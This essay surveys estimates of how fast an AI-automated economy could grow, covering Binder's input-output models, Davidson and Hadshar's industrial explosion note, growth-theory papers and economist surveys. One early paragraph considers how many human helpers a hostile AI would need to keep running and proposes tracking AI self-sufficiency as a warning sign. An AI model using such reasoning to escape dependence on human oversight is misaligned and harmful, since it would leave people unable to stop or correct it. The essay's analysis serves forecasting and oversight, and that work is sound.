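AI may be able to run an economy with very few people long before it can do so with none. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI population with millions of robots and only about a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and do the odd jobs the robots couldn't. Lee accepted that such an economy could come well before full self-sufficiency. He thought it would need tens of millions of people, but he wasn't sure of the number.

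His reason is that the work is spread over many places. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when the machines there get stuck. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of workers. If the number is 50 million, automating 99% of the work would reduce it to 500,000, and automating 99.99% would reduce it to 5,000, provided people could divide the remaining work efficiently. But if the work is spread over 100,000 sites, and each needs five people so that one is always on duty, the total stays at 500,000 even if each person is busy for only ten minutes a day.

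They may also be imagining economies of different sizes. Lee adds up the many products that a modern civilisation uses. An AI economy could do without most consumer goods and might concentrate its mines and factories in fewer places, which would reduce the number of people it needs. But Collier doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the production of chips and energy from everything else, and the remaining workers would also need food and housing. A few thousand people seems far too few until general-purpose robots can do most of the odd jobs at remote sites.

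The number of people AI systems need to keep running affects how dangerous a hostile AI would be, since it might find a few thousand willing or coerced helpers but would struggle to find ten million. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain from mines to data centres, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and track how many are still needed over time. A fall from tens of millions to a few hundred thousand would be a clear sign that AI was getting close to self-sufficiency, even if every site still had somebody on duty.

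## How fast automated industry could copy itself

Once an AI economy needs no people, its growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), begins with a single robot that costs $30,000 and does work for which a person would earn $30 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a robot working almost around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work in that time and pays for itself in six weeks.

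The price is a guess at what a humanoid robot would cost if mass-produced. Binder puts the current cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars but expects it to fall a lot, because a robot uses much the same parts as a car. At $300,000 per robot, the payback time would be nearly 14 months.

Even at $30,000, the number of robots couldn't keep doubling every six weeks. A robot's labour is worth $30 an hour only while the alternative is hiring a person, and a robot produces nothing without a factory, materials and electricity. So the factories, power stations and mines have to multiply along with the robots, and most of them take much longer than six weeks to pay for themselves.

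### A two-sector economy

A made-up economy with only machines and power stations shows how much difference this makes. AI supplies all the labour for free, and production has the following requirements.

| Yearly output | Machines needed | Power stations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machines | 25 | 50 |
| 100 power stations | 200 | 25 |

Twenty-five machines that together make 100 machines a year can copy themselves in three months. Copying the whole system would take longer, because the machines also need electricity from 50 power stations, and it takes a lot of machines to build those.

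Suppose the economy has 250 machines and 125 power stations. It uses 50 machines and 100 power stations to make 200 new machines a year, and the other 200 machines and 25 power stations to make 100 new power stations a year. Both stocks therefore grow by 80% a year before wear. If a tenth of each wears out every year, the net rate is 70%. Because new equipment starts work at once, growth compounds continuously, and the economy doubles in about a year. That is four times as long as the machines alone would need to copy themselves.

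The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything in balanced proportions. No other mix of machines and power stations can keep growing faster. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

The method is the same for hundreds of industries. If x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

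The first term on the right, Ax, is what industries use up, such as the steel that goes into cars. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. B lists the equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital required to grow at rate g. The Von Neumann rate is the largest g for which the equation has a solution with no negative outputs. In the two-sector example, A is zero and D is a tenth of B.

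### What US industry could do

Binder filled in this equation with US data for 398 industries. The US government's 2017 input-output tables, the latest detailed set, show what each industry buys from every other. Other official statistics cover each industry's equipment and buildings, how fast these wear out, and how many hours a week plants operate. He added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, which private industry needs but doesn't own. He also added two industries, one making robots and one running data centres, to replace human workers.

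The data centres are cheap if matching a human brain takes 1 petaflop (a million billion calculations) per second, which is Binder's central assumption. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and could replace about 130 people working normal hours. That is roughly $3,300 of hardware per person. But plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000, so Binder also ran the model with computing and robots both ten times as expensive.

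| How hard plants work | Growth rate per year with free labour | With robots and computing at central costs | With both ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, without stopping | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

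These figures come from the May 2026 revision, which used more realistic robot and computing costs and lowered the growth rates somewhat. Binder expects an automated economy to operate between the third and fourth rows, because robots don't need shifts but machines still have to cool down and cutting tools still wear out. The third row's central figure, 0.79 a year, means a doubling about every ten and a half months.

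Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter essay written that August for a general audience, understates the effect of higher robot and computing costs. It says a tenfold increase wouldn't change the growth rate significantly, but in the revised table the increase cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time to 18 months. That is still extremely fast by historical standards.

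Ordinary American factories could support such growth even though the American economy now grows at about 2% a year. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them. If machines can do the work, the economy can put nearly all its output into expansion. Construction and machinery would then make up about 37% of output, compared with 6% now, and robot manufacturing only 1.4%.

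The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with cruder data for 18 rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, where the data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

### Ore, electricity and waiting

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits, but for most metals this would barely slow it. Copper is probably the most important case. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy five times as large would have to use ore with about 0.25%, and would need roughly twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twenty times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75, because mining these metals is a small part of the economy.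 Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable must be thicker to carry the same current but weighs half as much.

Oil is a much bigger problem. People have already extracted about half the oil that current technology can recover, and Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large with today's methods would take more than the remainder. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.58. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

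An economy could run on electricity instead, though power stations that burn no fuel take more capital to build. At the costs that US government researchers project for 2030, growth would be about 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder accepts that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is too optimistic for an economy that runs all night.

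Construction delays also hold back growth more when everything else is growing quickly. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, materials that sit in an unfinished factory for two years could otherwise have multiplied nearly fivefold. If materials waited an average of one year for the building to become useful, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.60, and if they waited two years it would fall to 0.49. The average wait is about half the construction time, since builders don't need all the materials on the first day. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

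Binder combines these effects as follows. He assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

| Cumulative effects | Growth per year with maintenance stops | Growth per year without stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Paying for robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubling the equipment needed for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
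| Consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If it reinvests all its output, the economy doubles every nine to fourteen months. Binder intends the third row to cover the switch away from fossil fuels as well, but its growth rate is much higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 he finds for solar power with batteries and for nuclear power. Reducing those results for delays in the same proportion as in the table gives growth of about 0.4 a year. The economy would then double in a little under two years if it reinvested everything, and in three to four years if it consumed half its output. Cheaper solar panels would help, but with technology close to today's, "about a year" looks too fast for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.

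The last row depends on what people want rather than on engineering. Binder derives it from a standard economic model in which a society weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The model implies reinvesting a little over half of output, and he suspects that competition would push the share higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years. That difference would matter a great deal if they were military rivals. But citizens of a democracy who had just become much richer might well want to consume more of their new wealth.

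### Converting today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Ours has far too many shops and offices and not nearly enough machine-tool factories. If the two-sector economy had 250 machines but only five power stations, it could run only 40 of the machines, which would build 20 power stations a year. The other 210 would sit idle until there was enough electricity to run them.

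Binder modelled the conversion with a simpler version of the US data, covering 71 industries. In his model, a planner chooses what to build each year to reach rapid growth as soon as possible without letting anybody's living standards fall. Machinery and metal production double within months because the economy makes little of either today. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. He therefore treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's physical size.

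If existing plants work day and night, construction has no delays and consumption doesn't grow, energy production doubles in 2.4 years. If new capital takes half a year to become useful and the economy reinvests half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Under the cautious assumptions of a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, the first doubling still happens within seven years. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

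Investors wouldn't have to commit much at the start. In a still simpler model, Binder assumes they put a share of today's GDP each year into an autonomous sector, the part of the economy in which machines do everything. If they invest 13%, about what the US now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The difference is only about seven years because the autonomous sector doubles roughly once a year, and about seven doublings make up for investing 130 times less.

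Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and materials in the early years, so the period might not feel like a time of plenty. Binder also thinks factories might even hire more people during the boom.

This model starts when robots can already do all physical work and firms know how to use them. In practice, the first robot factories would take time to get going, which would delay the first doubling. But industry is also likely to automate a great deal and build extra power stations before the last human job disappears, which would speed it up. Four or five years seems a reasonable central estimate for the first doubling in a country that wants the expansion, and the second would be much quicker. Neither doubling needs new production technology apart from the robots and AI.

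### Factories designed for machines

An economy without human workers would have little reason to keep using the methods of 2017. Binder then estimated how fast it could grow using other methods, but only technology that exists or once existed. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

Robots don't need offices, canteens, driver's cabs or a personnel department. Removing these, and building as fast as anyone ever has, brings growth to 0.88 a year. Binder is more confident of the saving from removing what robots don't need than of the other savings.

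Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. Buying a machine that lasts thirty years makes sense today because interest rates are low. In an economy that doubles every year, the economy would be about a billion times larger by the time that machine wore out, so a flimsy one that cost much less would usually be a better buy. Binder doesn't know how far engineers could take this. His more ambitious case uses Claude's estimates of the limits for each type of equipment, which aren't based on measurements.

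Older production methods could also become useful again. For seventy years, manufacturers have raised output per worker mostly by giving each worker more machinery. This makes sense when labour is expensive, but it has increased the capital needed per unit of output, and America's Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. If robot labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery may be better than a modern one with five workers and a lot of machinery. When Binder let a computer choose among production methods from five years and added the other improvements, the growth rate reached 1.7 to 1.8.

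The delays matter more as everything else gets faster. In an economy where each unit of capital produces one unit of new capital a year, and each new unit takes six months to become useful, the growth rate is 0.70 a year. Doubling capital's productivity without shortening the delay raises the growth rate to only 1.13. Binder includes this effect, but he hasn't recalculated how quickly the new methods would use up oil and minerals. The four-to-eight-month range is therefore considerably less reliable than the rough figure of a year or two for existing methods.

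He also asked how fast energy production could double with much better technology. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day would take ten days to generate the energy used to make it. An economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than the panels could generate the energy to make new ones, however good its robots were. Current solar panels take a year or more to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years.

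Binder designed a solar system to last one year. Its panels are thin plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Including overnight storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has little time to spread that energy over the systems they produce. Counting the factories and delays, energy production could double every ten days to a month.

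Several parts of this design are speculative. Nobody makes its type of solar cell on a large scale, and a catalyst in its batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. The estimate also covers only energy. Chips and robots have much longer supply chains, which could easily be slower, and Binder doesn't offer a similar calculation for them. In his model of current technology without human workers, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

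### A tenfold gain, then robots, then days

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reached similar conclusions with much simpler methods. Davidson and Hadshar called it a rough research note and weren't very confident in it. Their account begins while people are still doing the physical work.

"The Industrial Explosion" estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers. Better instructions could bring the average worker close to the best, roughly doubling output. Better planning could bring the average firm close to the best, roughly tripling it. The number of manual workers could also roughly double if office workers whose jobs had disappeared moved into manual work. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output twelvefold, which the paper rounds down to ten.

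Commenters on *The Industrial Explosion* thought some of these figures were too low and others too high. David Manheim argued that the best workers might be many times better than average, so the estimate of the first gain could be too low. Another commenter pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers globally and that many office workers would rather live on unemployment benefits than do manual work, so the manual workforce is unlikely to double.

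The estimated gain from better firms is probably too large as well. Binder's data on American manufacturing show that a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He expects AI to close only about a third of the gap, because much of it comes from things like location and pricing. A tenfold gain would also need far more materials and electricity, which existing mines and power stations couldn't supply however well AI directed the staff. A two- or threefold gain in physical output before robots take over seems easier to believe, at least in the first few years.

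Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robots' first doubling time in two ways. One uses US manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Clever AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The other method resembles Binder's payback calculation. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive does $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it pays for itself in five months. But a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If the factory's owner normally recovers that cost over ten years, but robot numbers have to double in one, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. After adjustment for this and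 for the extra expense of building quickly, the estimated doubling time is one to two years, or about one year if free AI labour halves the cost of making robots.

Elsewhere in the same note, they describe the initial doubling time as "on the order of a few years". That seems more accurate for the economy as a whole, since both their methods leave out most of the time needed to convert existing industry. For a well-established autonomous sector, their estimate of about a year agrees with Binder's, but the two estimates aren't entirely independent because Binder was one of two people who suggested the first method to them.

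Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to take less time. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it. If robots and the rest of the equipment cost half as much to make, the same economy can make twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on the history of other products. If the first doubling takes a year, the possibilities are as follows.

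| Doublings of robot numbers before costs halve | Increase in robots before they double in under a week | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 times | 2 years |
| 3 | 260,000 times | 6 years |
| 5 | 1 billion times | 10 years |

They estimate that the Earth would have room even for the last row. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed as much power as a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. People had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots at the time of writing, so that would be a billion times as many.

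But counting doublings from the small number of humanoids exaggerates how far costs can fall. Power stations, mines and factories also have to become cheaper, and the world already has a great many of them, so fewer doublings remain. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one of these could improve more slowly and limit overall growth. They think world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is 10 to 13 doublings. If costs halve after every three doublings, industry's doubling time would fall to about two and a half to five weeks before energy ran short. If costs halve after every five, it would fall only to two or three months.

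Davidson and Hadshar look at living things to judge how fast machines could physically copy themselves. Bacteria might be too simple to build an industrial economy, but fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks, and they treat this as roughly the fastest possible speed.

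A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, when nobody thinks the cheetah sets a limit on how fast a machine can go. That is a good argument against treating biology as a strict limit. But animals have the advantage of eating complex molecules that other organisms have already made, while a factory has to start with rock. Duckweed is a better comparison because it makes its own food from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide and still doubles in a few days, although it can't smelt steel or make a computer chip.

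There is also a limit to how short the doubling time can get. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that growth can't become infinite on a definite date unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Concrete has to set, metal has to cool, and a solar panel installed at sunset produces nothing until morning. Industry could still double in weeks, and perhaps days, despite these delays, but the growth of an industry built from concrete and steel would eventually have to settle to a steady rate.

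### Chips, materials and laws

Advanced chips may be the most serious physical bottleneck. By Binder's central estimate, a robot working around the clock would need the equivalent of about a quarter of an AI chip, so 100 million robots would need 27 million chips. If matching a human brain took 100 times as much computing, the robots would need 2.7 billion chips, and the shortage of chips would matter far more than the shortage of robot bodies.

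Binder has replied that chips would be a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy. If new plants took a long time to build, investors could start more of them at once. Robots might also manage with less advanced chips, which are easier to make. But he hadn't studied the industry in detail and accepted that his data might miss a bottleneck within a larger category. The data probably do miss one, because an average for all semiconductor equipment doesn't show how quickly ASML could double its output of advanced chip-printing machines.

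This seems a good reason to expect delays in the first few doublings. It is less convincing as a permanent limit, because AI that could do all human work could also train more people and robots to make chip-printing machines and look for ways to use fewer chips. Still, someone who expects AI to need far more computing than a human brain should choose a rate closer to the tenfold-cost figure of 0.46 than to 0.79.

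Another commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected more generally that the argument ignored basic economics, because energy and raw materials would become so expensive that growth would stop. Prices would certainly rise at first. But in Binder's calculation, mines and power stations are among the things that multiply, so an economy can respond to a shortage of electricity by building more power stations, although it can't add to the oil in the ground.

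The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes the point about finite resources more carefully, saying that the world doesn't have enough of the kinds of resources we use now to support 30 times today's GDP. Thirty times is just under five doublings, so Binder's economy could run into this problem within about five years of reaching full speed. He agrees about oil. For most other resources he relies on substitutes and on lower-grade but abundant ores, and his metal-by-metal estimates stop at an economy ten times the size of today's. Growth beyond that depends on new technology. The objection is much stronger against a hundredfold expansion than against the first few doublings, which would be enough to transform the world.

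A few tasks that machines can't do would also slow growth less than one might expect. Binder points out that if people were still necessary for one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone who used to do the other nineteen could move to the last one. In practice the shortage would come earlier, especially if the remaining task was as specialised as maintaining chip-making machines.

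Governments could slow the expansion or forbid it. Binder's figures already partly reflect ordinary regulation, though not a ban, since he uses data from American industry as it operated under American law. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a summary of an interview with him, lists annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation" among the topics. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer within a few years, and the others would fear falling behind.

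He may underestimate how much a few governments could do early on. A permissive country can make its own steel and electric motors, but it can't easily make advanced AI chips, and very few companies sell the machines needed to make them. The governments that control those companies could delay automation almost everywhere for some years if they agreed to. This would be much harder once several countries had factories that could copy themselves.

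A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to Davidson and Hadshar's work. The calculations start after machines have learned to do all the work. Cotra and Lee disagree about that earlier step, so Lee could accept every number in the calculations and still expect no industrial explosion for fifty years.

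Binder's analysis accounts for the time factories take to build and the scarcity of minerals, two common reasons for expecting growth to stay near 2% even with full automation. Growth was still more than ten times that rate. The economists Trammell and Korinek, using growth theory instead of industrial data, also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research. Someone who accepts full automation and still expects slow growth needs a different reason, such as a ban, a chip bottleneck that AI can't get around, or owners who would rather spend the output than reinvest it.

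## What a one-year doubling of GDP would take

Doubling the number of machines every year would not by itself double GDP every year, because GDP also includes rent, haircuts, childcare and everything else people buy. The growth of each item counts in proportion to its share of spending. If half of all spending goes on machines, which double every year, and everything else grows at 3%, GDP takes nearly two years to double. For GDP to double in one year, the economy has to make little except machines, or almost everything in it has to grow very fast.

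### Why labour holds growth back

Investment can give a country more factories and computers but not more workers, so extra equipment eventually adds little output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more laptops, which raises output at first but stops helping when nobody is left to use them. If AI could do the user's work, investment could supply workers as well as laptops. Returns would then stop diminishing, and each round of investment would fund a larger one.

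That would restart the old loop in which extra output supported extra people. Davidson says the loop ended in about 1880, when people in the richest countries began to respond to rising incomes by having fewer children.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the simplest version of such an economy as

Y = AK + BL

Y is yearly output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is how many new machines each machine can build in a year. If A is 1, machines don't wear out, and owners reinvest 70% of what their machines produce, the number of machines doubles in about a year. If A rises because machines get better at building machines, each doubling takes less time.

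Land and minerals complicate this, because robots can't make more of them. Long-run growth in Trammell and Korinek's model is then

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ (1 − α)

where α is the share of income that goes to inputs that investment can increase. Today that share is about a third, so if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5%. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so full automation could raise α to 95%, and the same 1% would then produce growth of 20%. For output to double every year, technology would have to improve by about 3.5% a year, roughly three and a half times the recent American rate. Growth could be faster than the formula implies for a while, since land takes time to become scarce.

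### When one task in ten stays human

If machines can't do everything, growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. For example, σ is 2 if a 1% fall in the relative price of one input leads firms to use 2% more of it relative to the other. When σ is above 1, enough of the cheap input can make up for any shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input caps output, as flour does for a baker with unlimited ovens.

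Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard production function to work out the ceiling. With only two groups of tasks, it is

Y = [(1 − f) × M^ρ + f × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here f is the share of tasks that only people can do, M is the amount of work in each automated task, and H is the amount in each human task. M, H and output all start at 1. If f is 10%, output rises as follows when machines do more work on the other 90%.

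| Work on each automated task | Output if σ is 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle | Output if σ is 0.5 and they all move to the human tasks | Output if σ is 2 and they stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 5.3 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 53 | 83 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 92 | 816 |
| 1 million times | 10 | 100 | 810,000 |

If σ is 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle, output can rise at most tenfold, however cheap the machines' work becomes. If they all retrain for the remaining jobs, ten times as many people do those jobs, and the limit rises to a hundredfold. If σ is 2, output has no upper limit.

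Near a ceiling, almost all the money goes to the human tasks. If σ is 0.5, displaced workers stay idle and machine work grows a thousandfold, the 90% of tasks that machines do account for less than 1% of spending. As an economy automates more, its growth depends more on the tasks it hasn't automated. This shift in spending is an extreme case of the Baumol effect, or cost disease. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely* explains that wages rise even in jobs where productivity doesn't, because employers have to keep workers from leaving for jobs where it does. So haircuts get more expensive relative to televisions even though barbers work no faster.

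Partial automation could still raise output a great deal. If all displaced workers move to the tasks that stay human, output can rise by a factor of up to (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where f is the share of tasks that stay human and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ between capital and labour in the United States. They think 5–10% of tasks might stay human because customers want a person to do them. With σ at about 0.7, output could then rise by a factor of between 2,000 and 20,000. In a case they consider pessimistic, with a quarter of tasks staying human and σ at a third, it could rise eightfold. If no displaced workers find other work, output in the pessimistic case would only double, over however long automation takes.

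A high ceiling doesn't guarantee fast growth either. A ten-thousandfold rise spread evenly over 80 years is only 12% growth a year. But when σ is below 1, growth tends to come late, because the last tasks to be automated are the worst bottlenecks. Suppose machines take over 2% of today's tasks each year and do them for almost nothing, while workers move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5, output grows by 4% in the first year, by 9% in the year after half the tasks have been automated, and by 56% in the year after nine-tenths have been. Two years later, it more than doubles in a single year. In practice, the supply of machines would limit growth by then, so the final rate would depend on how quickly factories could copy themselves. Still, decades of modest growth would be weak evidence against explosive growth at the end.

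### From 1% a decade to 30% a year

The best-known low estimate, by Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points to growth a year, or about 1% to GDP after a decade, as reported in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025). To estimate the productivity gain, Acemoglu multiplies the share of work tasks that AI can affect by the share of those worth automating soon, and then by the average cost saving on each. The website Price of Thinking puts the two shares at about a fifth and a quarter, so AI would take over about 5% of tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting productivity gain as 0.07 points a year, or 0.7% over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 14%. Extra investment accounts for the rest of the 1% increase in GDP.

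Acemoglu's calculation assumes that AI's abilities stay roughly where they were in 2024, when he wrote it, and leaves out any discoveries AI might make. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year with different inputs. They got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, seven to nineteen times Acemoglu's estimate.

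This formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI did every task at no cost, multiplying the three shares would give a gain of 100%, but output would actually be limited only by the supply of machines and materials. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it may be a good guide to a chatbot's effect on the economy of 2030, but not to the effect of full automation. Acemoglu can therefore forecast a 1% gain and sign a statement warning of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution without contradicting himself.

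At the other end of the range, Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. One of their arguments assumes no technological progress. They calculate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a central estimate of the brain's computing power. If AI workers could do every job, growth would pass 30% a year in an economy that invested 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country. Growth in their model is proportional to investment, so doubling output every year would require investing about 46% of it, or about two-thirds if 30% of the equipment wore out each year. They leave out the cost of robots. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power as the central estimate, even an economy that invested all its output would barely reach 30% growth.

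Erdil and Besiroglu then go through nine objections. They rate five of them, including regulation, scarce resources and slow automation, as unlikely to prevent explosive growth (a 10–33% chance each) and the other four as very unlikely to (1–10% each). The chance that at least one of the nine prevents it can still be high. If the chances were 20% for each of the five and 5% for each of the four, and the obstacles were independent, growth would get past all nine only about 27% of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu expect better odds, since AI clever enough to get round one bottleneck could probably get round others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century, and that any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low.

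Davidson's odds were slightly lower. He gave more than a one-in-three chance of 30% growth a year if robots could do any job more cheaply than people. He also saw good reason in economic statistics to doubt that growth would reach that rate by 2041, because no part of the economy was showing signs of it. Growth of 30% is far short of a one-year doubling, so the chance of a doubling must be lower than any of these figures.

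Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how an economy could reach a one-year doubling. In the model, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more of the work. This raises output, which pays for more investment. The model also includes the cost of expanding quickly, tasks that hold up other tasks, and resources in fixed supply. Users choose the inputs, so there is no single forecast. According to Harford, Epoch AI expects growth of more than 20% a year once certain conditions are met.

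*GATE* leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, which biases its growth rates downwards. But it also assumes that an ideal planner makes all investment decisions in consumers' interest and, in the standard version, knows in advance how AI will develop. Real investors would be more cautious, so the model's growth rates are closer to what an economy could achieve than to what we should expect from ours.

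Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows for explosive growth, and show that an undergraduate textbook model can produce it. But they doubt that five assumptions will all hold in the next 10 to 15 years. Automation would have to be fast in every sector, people would have to keep spending on what machines make, firms would need buyers and a reason to invest, AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little damage, and AI would have to automate research. The last isn't strictly necessary, since Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. The first two are much harder to do without. If either fails, the economy falls under one of the table's columns with a ceiling.

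### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists don't expect anything close to a one-year doubling, even if AI advances quickly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of US growth, both overall and if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median forecasts.

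| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | The same, if AI advances rapidly | 2045–49, if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Even if it happened, the economy would take 20 years to double at their median forecast growth rate for the 2040s. The median AI expert thought growth had a one-in-ten chance of reaching 9.3%, although some gave much higher figures.

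These forecasts are surprisingly low for a scenario in which, by 2050, AI would have been better than people at most tasks for twenty years. They imply that US GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger after rapid progress than under the economists' ordinary forecasts. In the production function above, with σ at 0.5, machines would produce that gain by doing 11% of tasks almost for free if displaced workers move to other jobs, or 20% if those workers stay idle. The true share would be somewhat higher, because the ordinary forecasts already include some benefit from AI.

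The economists' main reason was that firms take decades to adopt a new technology, as they did with electricity. They also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but they seem unlikely to hold back nearly all of the gain for twenty years. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), the researchers suggested that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, or that the wording of the scenarios may have affected their answers. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed more about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

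Later surveys in 2026 had optimistic results but used vaguer questions. 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* reports that 54% of 94 economists polled by the *Financial Times* expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries over the next ten years. In an August survey by the World Economic Forum, 69% of chief economists expected meaningful productivity gains, according to Gulf News' *WEF survey*. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80% of each group in a Forecasting Research Institute study expected little about the world to have changed by the end of 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the $44 trillion figure possible under conditions resembling a singularity. US GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so even Clark's figure is well short of a doubling in five years.

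Growth so far looks ordinary. Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, puts average US growth at 2.4% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, and 2.2% over the following year. Worldwide, productivity growth fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s, and the World Bank expects about 0.8% this decade without a major change in technology.

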